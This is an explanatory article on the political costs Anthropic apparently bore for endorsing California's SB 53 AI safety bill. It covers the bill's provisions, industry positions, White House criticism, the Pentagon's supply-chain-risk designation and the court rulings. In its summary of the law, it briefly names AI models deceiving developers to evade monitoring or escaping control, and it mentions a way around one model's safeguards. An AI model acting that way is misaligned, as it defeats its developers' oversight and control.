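# Political costs borne by AI companies that support safety regulation

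## The safety bills and where the AI companies stood

A political cost is a loss that officials, investors, business partners or campaign groups impose on a company because of its public position on AI regulation. The main example is Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Like OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, it is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models. In September 2025 Anthropic publicly backed SB 53, a California safety bill that the technology industry's main trade groups opposed. Over the following year, federal officials attacked the company, the Pentagon shut it out of defence work, and Anthropic warned prospective investors of a political backlash. People disagree about how much of this resulted from its support for regulation, and about whether its example discourages other companies.

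SB 53 was the second attempt at such a law by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. His first, SB 1047, had failed a year earlier, and most of the positions companies took in 2025 originated in the debate over that bill.

### SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a later analysis for legislators, says that before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent "critical harm". Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable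 risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the bill's scope. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

The bill also required each developer to write a safety protocol that identified a testing procedure, explained how the tests accounted for later modifications of the model, and stated its requirements in enough detail to show whether the developer had met them, according to *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

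Most of the industry fought the bill. Google told lawmakers that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta wrote that it would deter innovation, Local News Matters reported. The startup investor Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter against it. OpenAI also opposed it, but Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported it in a post on X.

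Anthropic changed its position on SB 1047 during 2024. *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), a company-by-company comparison from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours such laws, reports that Anthropic first raised concerns about key provisions and helped to shape the final version. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then gave the bill cautious support because he thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic "publicly opposed" the bill, a description closer to the company's first position than to its last. Amodei later told the broadcaster KQED (2025) that the company had "mixed feelings" because it thought the bill's central idea was good but feared that precise mandatory tests would quickly go out of date.

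Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he appointed a working group of academics and policy experts to propose a better approach. The group's June 2025 report emphasised transparency and incident reporting.

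### What SB 53 requires

Wiener built the second bill on that report. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their safety practices and follow them, whereas SB 1047 prescribed what developers had to do to make a model safe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer," which together with its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

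The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

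A large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework describes how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also follow its own framework. Failing to do so violates state law, which gives the disclosure rules some force.

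Large frontier developers publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments and the results. Smaller frontier developers publish a much less detailed report, covering items such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

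All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of these incidents involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

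The whistleblower rules bar developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face such a fine. Some press reports gave the maximum as $10 million, the figure in an earlier draft. To address opponents' concerns, Wiener lowered it to $1 million between July and September 2025, and also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.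 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, still called the law a step forward but wanted stronger outside evaluation (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*).

The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

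### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments and in the final week of the legislative session. KQED described Anthropic as the first large AI company to do so.

Anthropic's statement gives several reasons for supporting SB 53. The bill relies on disclosure and avoids what the company called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It would write into law practices that Anthropic and several rivals already followed, such as publishing a safety policy and a detailed document on each model's capabilities and limits. It also exempts startups and smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. Anthropic's most substantial argument is that as models grow more powerful, developers have a growing incentive to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with one another, and that if all of them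 must disclose, none can gain an advantage by stopping.

Anthropic said that the federal government should ideally handle frontier AI safety, rather than a "patchwork of state regulations," but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." It also wanted the bill to go further by having developers give more detail about their tests and letting regulators update the rules. It warned that a threshold based on computing power could miss some powerful models.

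Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 would require, so it would have to change little to comply. That leaves room for the suspicion that the company endorsed the bill because it wanted rules that suited it. Amodei seems to have anticipated this. "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition," he told KQED, explaining why he liked the bill's distinction between large and small companies.

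### The trade groups and the other developers

The Assembly committee's register of positions lists nine business groups as opponents of the bill. The Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, both national technology trade groups, were among the five that opposed it outright. The other four, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further.

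Their objections varied in quality. In a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and argued that published reports could expose business secrets or help attackers. But it also objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the final bill did not contain. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association addressed the current text in their joint letter. They objected to $1 million fines for what might be paperwork errors and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. Their main argument was that the rules should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They said the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that small firms can build powerful models, and that the governor's own working group had cautioned against thresholds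 based on company size.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, made nearly the opposite complaint, that the law risked "squeezing out startups". The two objections are hard to satisfy together, because extending the heavier duties to small developers of powerful models would add to the burden on startups. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, a group that co-sponsored the bill, replied that training a covered model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than any tiny startup can spend.

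The register lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as neither supporters nor opponents. OpenAI came nearest to a public argument against the bill. In a letter to Newsom on 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company's head of global affairs asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Lehane warned against duplicate and inconsistent rules but did not mention SB 53. The final law does a small part of what Lehane asked, letting the state accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. After the signing, OpenAI said it was "pleased" with the result, which it described as a path toward harmonisation with the federal government.

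Meta was milder, calling SB 53 a step toward balanced regulation while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, as reported in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. It said the same after the bill became law. Google left the matter to TechNet, which represents the company.

Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* counts Meta and OpenAI among the "most vocal opponents" of SB 53, but the Future of Life Institute records no public stance on the bill for either company. The documents better support the second account, though OpenAI was plainly arguing against this kind of law.

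| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal override of state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No formal position; asked for other schemes to count as compliance | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | No formal position; represented by TechNet | Called for federal leadership |
| Meta | Opposed | No formal position; "a step" toward balanced rules | Supported |
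| xAI | Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance |

### The federal government

The last column refers to preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and the Trump administration favoured light regulation in the name of innovation. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to go further by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the president's budget bill, the "Big, Beautiful Bill". Congress voted to remove the moratorium. If it had become law, California could hardly have passed SB 53.

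Anthropic had opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws. In an October 2025 statement, covered in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), Amodei said many other AI companies had opposed it too, so Anthropic was less isolated on the ban than on SB 53. The Future of Life Institute reads the company's preference for a federal standard, in the SB 53 announcement, as a departure from its earlier defence of the states. But a company can want one national law and still object to a ban on state laws while no national law exists. Anthropic's disagreement with the administration was also limited. In the same statement Amodei praised the White House's AI Action Plan, and a month earlier he had spoken in favour of its relaxed approach to regulation. He made the October statement in reply to David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, who had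 attacked the company's motives a few days before.

### What an endorsement is

An endorsement is a company's public statement that a particular bill should become law. In California, an organisation states its position in a letter to the legislature or the governor, and committee staff enter its name in a public list for or against the bill. A year later, OpenAI sent the governor such a letter about a different bill, on children's use of companion chatbots. The heading of the letter, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), ends with the word "SUPPORT".

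Companies express general support for regulation much more often than they endorse a specific bill, and general support commits them to little. Meta could say that it "supports balanced AI regulation" without asking legislators to vote for anything. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also made voluntary promises about safety testing, but a company can revise such promises when they become inconvenient. A company that endorses a bill is backing specific duties and penalties before legislators have decided whether to pass them.

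A company breaks ranks when it endorses a bill that the industry's trade groups or most rival companies oppose. Anthropic did so on SB 53, since the main technology trade groups all opposed the bill. It was the only frontier developer among more than fifty registered supporters, most of them advocacy groups, unions and research organisations. Whether most rival companies opposed the bill is less clear, because Anthropic's largest rivals did not register a position.

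The silent companies had little reason to speak up, because a trade group can oppose a bill on its members' behalf without any one of them having to defend the position in public. If the bill passes anyway, it binds them and the endorser equally, but the endorser also has a public record that opponents can use. Anthropic acknowledged the commercial risk of its advocacy in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. As Lansing quotes the filing, the rules that Anthropic advocates could increase its own compliance burdens, restrict how it develops and releases products, and "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors."

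## What counts as a political cost, and how to tell what caused it

A loss that follows an endorsement is a political cost only if someone imposed it because of the company's public position on policy. This definition excludes the cost of complying with a law, the loss of a customer over contract terms, and the effects of AI's general unpopularity, although a company that backs regulation may also suffer all of these.

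SB 53 binds every large frontier developer, regardless of its position on the bill. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) says that Anthropic proposed an early version of the revenue threshold. Supporting the bill could raise Anthropic's compliance costs only by helping the bill pass, which would also raise its rivals' costs.

Contract terms are harder to separate from politics. Anthropic limits what customers, including governments, may do with its models. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. If the Pentagon had only bought from another supplier, Anthropic would have suffered an ordinary commercial loss. But the Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This is a formal finding that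 a supplier endangers national security, and it lets the Pentagon bar the supplier's products from defence work. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Both sides of the resulting lawsuits accept that a government department may change suppliers, but they dispute the other measures the government took. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its vendors as undisputed and ruled only against the broader measures. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, criticised that decision but agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

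General worry about AI affects companies that never endorsed safety regulation. *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on one Friday in June 2026, OpenAI announced it was holding back wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, while the Commerce Department relaxed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model. OpenAI had taken no formal position on SB 53. Anthropic would therefore probably have faced some federal intervention whatever it had said about the bill, though the government treated it more harshly than OpenAI.

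### Who imposes the costs

| Who imposes the cost | What the company may lose | Why the cause is hard to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Reputation, access, a say in federal policy | Officials often air several grievances at once |
| Procurement agencies | Contracts, and sales to other government contractors | Agencies also have operational reasons for choosing a supplier |
| Regulators | Freedom to release or export a product; legal fees | Regulators use the same powers on companies that stayed silent |
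| Investors and business partners | Capital and sales | They usually react to what the government does, not to the endorsement |
| Campaign groups | Elections, when the groups defeat candidates who share the company's position | The groups oppose a policy that many others also support |

When the government does one of these things because of what a company said or advocated, it is retaliation, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. Investors and super PACs may shun a company for its opinions without breaking that rule. A super PAC is a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

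Costs can also spread from one group to another. After the Pentagon acted, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, expressing what the company described to the court as fear and confusion about being associated with it. Investors raised similar worries. The customers were afraid of the government and did not need to have any view on SB 53, so whether their reaction was a cost of supporting regulation depends on why the government acted. If the Pentagon acted because of the contract dispute, the lost sales were a cost of that dispute too.

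### The argument in five premises

The claim that such costs discourage other companies from supporting regulation has five premises:

1. A company publicly backed a regulation that most of its industry opposed.
2. The company then suffered losses.
3. It suffered them because it had backed the regulation.
4. Other companies read the events that way.
5. Some of those companies therefore stay silent about bills they would otherwise have endorsed.

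If the fourth and fifth premises hold, punishing one company makes other companies less willing to endorse regulation. The first two premises are documented for Anthropic, though it is unclear where its largest rivals stood on SB 53.

Deterrence can work even if the third premise is false. If a rival's lobbyists believe, even wrongly, that Anthropic suffered for endorsing SB 53, they will advise their own company to keep quiet. The third premise still matters because it determines whether the next company to endorse an unpopular bill runs a real risk of similar treatment. If it is false, other companies are afraid of something that would probably not happen to them, and a better account of the events might change their minds.

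The fifth premise is about what companies would have done in other circumstances, so their silence alone cannot establish it. Google, for example, left SB 53 to its trade group before anyone had punished Anthropic.

### Other reasons for the hostility

The third premise is difficult because the administration had many other complaints about Anthropic, some of them older than its endorsement of SB 53.

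One dispute concerned law enforcement. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, reported on 17 September 2025, nine days after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, that the company had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies. Its usage policy prohibited domestic surveillance, which limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. In some cases Claude models were the only leading models cleared for top-secret work, so the contractors had no easy substitute. Two anonymous senior officials complained that the policy did not define domestic surveillance, and they suspected Anthropic of enforcing it selectively for political reasons. OpenAI's policy prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which seemed to leave room for lawful police work. The officials' complaint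 was not about SB 53, and one of them acknowledged that Anthropic's policy had long been in effect.

Another complaint was partisan. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* reported that by May 2025 White House officials were already complaining about the company's hiring of Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had both worked for President Biden. Ben Buchanan, another former Biden official, was advising the company. Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* also found that the hires had aggravated Trump officials working on AI. In March 2026, days after the ban, David Sacks was still posting about Biden's AI staff going to Anthropic, and MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reproduced his remarks with approval.

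Anthropic's hiring was less one-sided than this suggests. Amodei said it had recruited from both parties and had former senior Trump officials on an advisory council. On 13 February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). The ban came two weeks later, so either the partisan grievance was not decisive or the appointment came too late to help.

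Amodei's politics also irritated the White House. eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025) notes that he had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president and had been absent from White House technology events. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he had also likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and criticised the administration's policy on chip exports. Kahn thinks the root cause of the conflict was Anthropic's refusal to flatter the White House when nearly every other large technology company had done so.

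Within hours of the ban, Amodei listed what he thought had caused it in a memo to staff, which later leaked. In the passages quoted by The Daily Beast, he said that Anthropic had not donated to Trump, had not offered him "dictator-style praise", had supported AI regulation, had told the truth about issues such as job losses, and had kept to its limits on military use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a Trump super PAC. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei soon apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". The memo is weak evidence of what officials were thinking, since Amodei could only guess. But he had a strong incentive to present his company as punished for supporting AI safety, yet he listed its support for regulation as one of five causes.

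Anthropic's lobbying against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws is hard to classify. It was support for regulation in a broad sense, but opposing a ban on state laws is different from asking a legislature to pass a law. Opposing the ban was also much more popular, since the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Semafor reported that this lobbying, along with an Anthropic adviser's criticism of a deal to send AI technology to Gulf states, had angered officials by May 2025, months before the company endorsed SB 53. The endorsement therefore cannot have caused that anger, though it may have added to it.

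### Three tests of cause

In one of Anthropic's two court challenges to the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a two-step test for retaliation. The company must first show that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in what the government did. The government can then escape liability by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. The second step is also useful outside court, because officials can resent a company's views on regulation without the resentment changing what they do.

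The California court ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, but in September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it 2–1. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the Pentagon had harmed the company, but saw no causal connection between the two, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the statute did not authorise the designation and did not decide the speech question. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

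The most direct test is to look at the reasons officials gave. When Sacks attacked Anthropic, he accused it of regulatory capture, meaning the shaping of rules to serve its own interest, and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He was responding to an essay on AI's dangers by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, but Bloomberg, as relayed by eWeek, described the company's endorsement of SB 53 as a catalyst for the attack. Even Sacks had more than one complaint. Within days he said that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as a "foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*.

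The Pentagon gave different reasons. In a memo justifying the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, objected to the company's terms of service, to an "approval role" that he said it wanted in military operations, to its conduct in the press, and to an executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation. He did not cite state AI laws as a reason. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, mocked "effective altruism", a philanthropic movement whose members have long worried about AI risk, but his demand was for unrestricted lawful use of the models.

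Stated reasons can be unreliable because an official who knows retaliation is illegal will look for a lawful reason to give. They can also be read in opposite ways. The California judge took Hegseth's insults as evidence that he was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought that such rhetoric was a poor guide and that the substance of his post was contractual. Even if the California court is right, its ruling doesn't establish that the Pentagon retaliated over SB 53, a California safety bill, because the speech it found the government had punished was Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's position on military AI and surveillance.

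The order of events also suggests that Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 did not cause the designation. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and it kept negotiating for months after the September endorsement. Hegseth announced the exclusion on 27 February 2026, nearly six months after the endorsement and one day after Amodei's final public refusal of the contract term. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on this sequence. It noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, and that talks had continued even after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons.

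The California court used the same method to reach the opposite result. Anthropic's usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government praised Claude and, after an 18-month review, gave the company a top-secret facility clearance. The judge reasoned that since the restrictions had not alarmed anyone before, Anthropic's decision to argue in public had provoked the punishment. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because the Pentagon's policy had changed. Its demand to remove the restrictions dated from autumn 2025, and on 9 January 2026 Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard condition of AI contracts. The lack of alarm under the earlier policy is weak evidence of how the Pentagon would have treated a quiet refusal under the new one.

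The timing of a political cost can help identify its trigger, but is less useful for ruling out resentment that had built up slowly. By December 2025, relations were bad enough that Amodei went to Washington to mend them, meeting administration officials and senators (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). The hostility also changed over time, and by May 2026 the White House was moving towards taking Anthropic back because its models were too powerful to ignore, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

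The best evidence would come from comparing two companies that differ in only one respect, but no such pair exists. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 and had a much easier time in Washington. It also had a looser surveillance policy and a deal with the Pentagon, and its president gave heavily to Trump's cause. Any of these could explain the difference. Kahn observes that no other technology company has faced comparable attacks from the administration, but this doesn't help to choose between the explanations. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, a stricter bill, and then spent heavily to elect Trump. His case is only weak evidence that the administration tolerates support for regulation from loyal allies, because he backed the bill in 2024, before Trump's officials were in office to object.

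The closest available comparison is between Anthropic before and after its final refusal to the Pentagon. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and did not give that refusal until late February 2026. Between those dates, officials insulted and complained about the company, but it kept its defence work.

### Two hypothetical companies

Suppose a company with Anthropic's staff, chief executive and record had endorsed SB 53 and then accepted every term the Pentagon proposed. It would probably still have faced Sacks's attack and lost some influence over federal policy, because the grievances behind both were about state regulation. It might also have kept quarrelling with the FBI and the Secret Service, whose use of Claude was a separate matter.

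If Anthropic had accepted all lawful uses of its models, the supply chain risk designation would very probably not have happened. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to designate the company unless it accepted by 5 p.m. on the 27th, a threat that makes sense only if accepting would have prevented the designation. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. One piece of evidence against this view is that government lawyers later argued Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read as a concession that accepting the terms would not have been enough. Hegseth's ultimatum is better evidence because he made it before there was a lawsuit to defend. It is much less clear whether accepting would have spared Anthropic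 the later export controls, because those followed the discovery of a way around the safeguards on one of its models.

Suppose a company had opposed SB 53, as the trade groups did, but refused the same two military uses. Sacks would have had little reason to blame it for state regulation. It would almost certainly still have lost its Pentagon contract, because Hegseth's January policy required the disputed term in every AI contract. Opposing SB 53 would not have protected it from the designation either, whichever court is right. On the D.C. Circuit's view, refusal alone could have brought the designation, while on the California court's view, the outcome would have depended on whether the company took its case to the press.

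This second case is less certain, because a company with friends in the administration might have got a quieter settlement. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors had "never raised" its concerns, so Anthropic can't be compared with a friendly company that also refused. OpenAI's deal, announced within hours of the ban, reportedly included a "safety layer". If that layer is effective, a better-liked company obtained some of what Anthropic wanted. If it is "safety theater", as Amodei called it, OpenAI had largely accepted the Pentagon's position.

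Neither case rules out a combined effect. The quarrel over state laws may have made officials quicker to treat a contract dispute as hostility. Trump's description of Anthropic as a "radical left" company suggests a dislike that went beyond one contract clause, but the months of patient negotiation suggest that this dislike had little effect until Anthropic refused. If both disputes contributed, the endorsement helped cause the designation but was not enough to cause it alone, and a company with no other quarrel in Washington would risk much less by endorsing a bill.

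## Attacks by officials and the charge of regulatory capture

White House officials publicly attacked Anthropic in October 2025, about five weeks after it endorsed SB 53 and two weeks after Newsom signed the bill. Of the company's political costs, these attacks are the most clearly linked to its support for regulation, because the officials complained openly about state AI laws. They were also the mildest, since for several months the officials did little more than talk.

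### The exchange of October 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave a talk at a conference in Berkeley and published it in his newsletter on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds that they are real creatures. He said that AI systems were "more akin to something grown than something made" and had started to contribute code to the tools used to build their successors, and that he was "deeply afraid".

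Clark's talk contained little policy, and he did not mention SB 53 or any other bill. He wanted AI companies to listen to people's worries, and he urged the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But in one passage that could feed a critic's suspicions, he predicted that a public crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" and said he wanted transparency rules in place before it came.

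Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on most things and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared disclosure to food and medicine labels, and argued that simple rules now could help AI avoid the restrictive regulation that the nuclear industry ended up with.

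In the same week, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, accused AI safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country", Nolan reported.

On 15 October a Bloomberg columnist argued that Anthropic's principles had made it a target (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks denied this and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as the administration's foe.

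Sacks made his "woke AI" remark on 20 October, during an argument with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor. Hoffman had called Anthropic "one of the good guys", and his venture capital firm had invested in it. Sacks replied that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", according to 404 Media.

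Amodei published his statement the following day without naming Sacks. He listed where he agreed with the administration, mentioned Anthropic's Pentagon agreement and its offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval. He answered the "woke" charge by citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most competitors' models. He made no concessions on regulation and defended the endorsement of SB 53. Although he meant the statement to ease tensions, he also criticized the administration's export policy, arguing that selling advanced chips to China threatened American leadership far more than one state law that applied only to the largest companies.

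### What the officials objected to

Both officials tied their complaint to state law. Sacks wrote about a "state regulatory frenzy" and later about "Blue states like California", and Krishnan also singled out California, where Newsom had just signed SB 53. Their stated reasons are more trustworthy than most, because officials may lawfully criticise a company's lobbying and so these two had no need for a pretext.

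However, neither man named California's SB 53 in the posts that reporters quoted, and their complaint could equally have been about Anthropic's campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws. Axios' *New AI battle* discusses the two together, reporting that Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed SB 53. Lee also wrote that Sacks's frustration had been building for months, so the endorsement probably only brought it into the open.

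Sacks was wrong that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for California's efforts. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the company first responded by raising concerns about it. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, incident reports and whistleblowers, and no part of it governs the political slant of a model's answers, so the phrase "woke AI" was also wrong. The phrase helped Sacks by making a disclosure law sound partisan.

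### How a rule can raise rivals' costs

Sacks repeated the capture charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. According to the charge, as set out in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet and that eliminate competition from startups and open-source models. The charge is true of SB 53 only if Anthropic influenced the law, the law hurts its competitors more than it hurts Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted that result.

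The charge of regulatory capture depends much more on how the law affects competitors than on whether Anthropic influenced it. Anthropic had at least a little influence, since Amodei says it proposed an early version of the revenue threshold. But every group that lobbied on the bill was trying to influence it, including the trade groups that opposed it.

Economists call the mechanism "raising rivals' costs". A company normally loses money when a rule makes its product more expensive to supply. But if the rule raises a competitor's costs by much more, the competitor sells less, the market price rises, and the company may gain more than the rule costs it.

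In a textbook model of two competing companies, a rule raises a company's profit only if it adds more than twice as much to the rival's unit cost as to the company's own. The model assumes that the companies sell the same product, each decides how much to supply, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The first company's profit is then proportional to (A − 2c₁ + c₂)², where A is the highest price any customer would pay, c₁ is the company's own cost per unit and c₂ is its rival's. If a rule adds a to the company's unit cost and r to the rival's, the expression in brackets changes by r − 2a. A rule that adds the same amount to both unit costs therefore lowers both companies' profits.

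Disclosure rules differ in that most of their cost is fixed. A safety report takes about as much work whether a model has a thousand users or a billion, so it does not change the cost of serving one more customer and has little effect on prices. Such a rule can help an established company only by keeping out or driving out competitors too small to afford compliance.

Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If complying with SB 53 cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. For Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, it would be about 0.07%, or one-fourteenth the share. But a company that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model is unlikely to abandon the business because of a cost equal to 1% of its revenue.

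### Whether SB 53 does this

SB 53 imposes no duties on most startups and only its lighter duties on the rest, so it puts Anthropic at a disadvantage relative to them. It is hard to see how the law could be "damaging the startup ecosystem", as Sacks put it, unless California's example encourages other laws that do the harm.

404 Media reads Amodei's statement as meaning that Anthropic did not support the bill until it exempted all but the biggest developers. If so, that counts against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company trying to burden small competitors would not hold out for their exemption. A cynic could reply that the exemption was an easy way to head off this accusation, but the small companies are exempt either way.

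SB 53 adds little cost for large developers that already published safety policies and test results, as Anthropic and several of its rivals did. It adds more for large developers that had disclosed less or planned to cut back. These are the only rivals whose costs the law plausibly raises by more than Anthropic's, which fits Anthropic's argument for making every large developer disclose.

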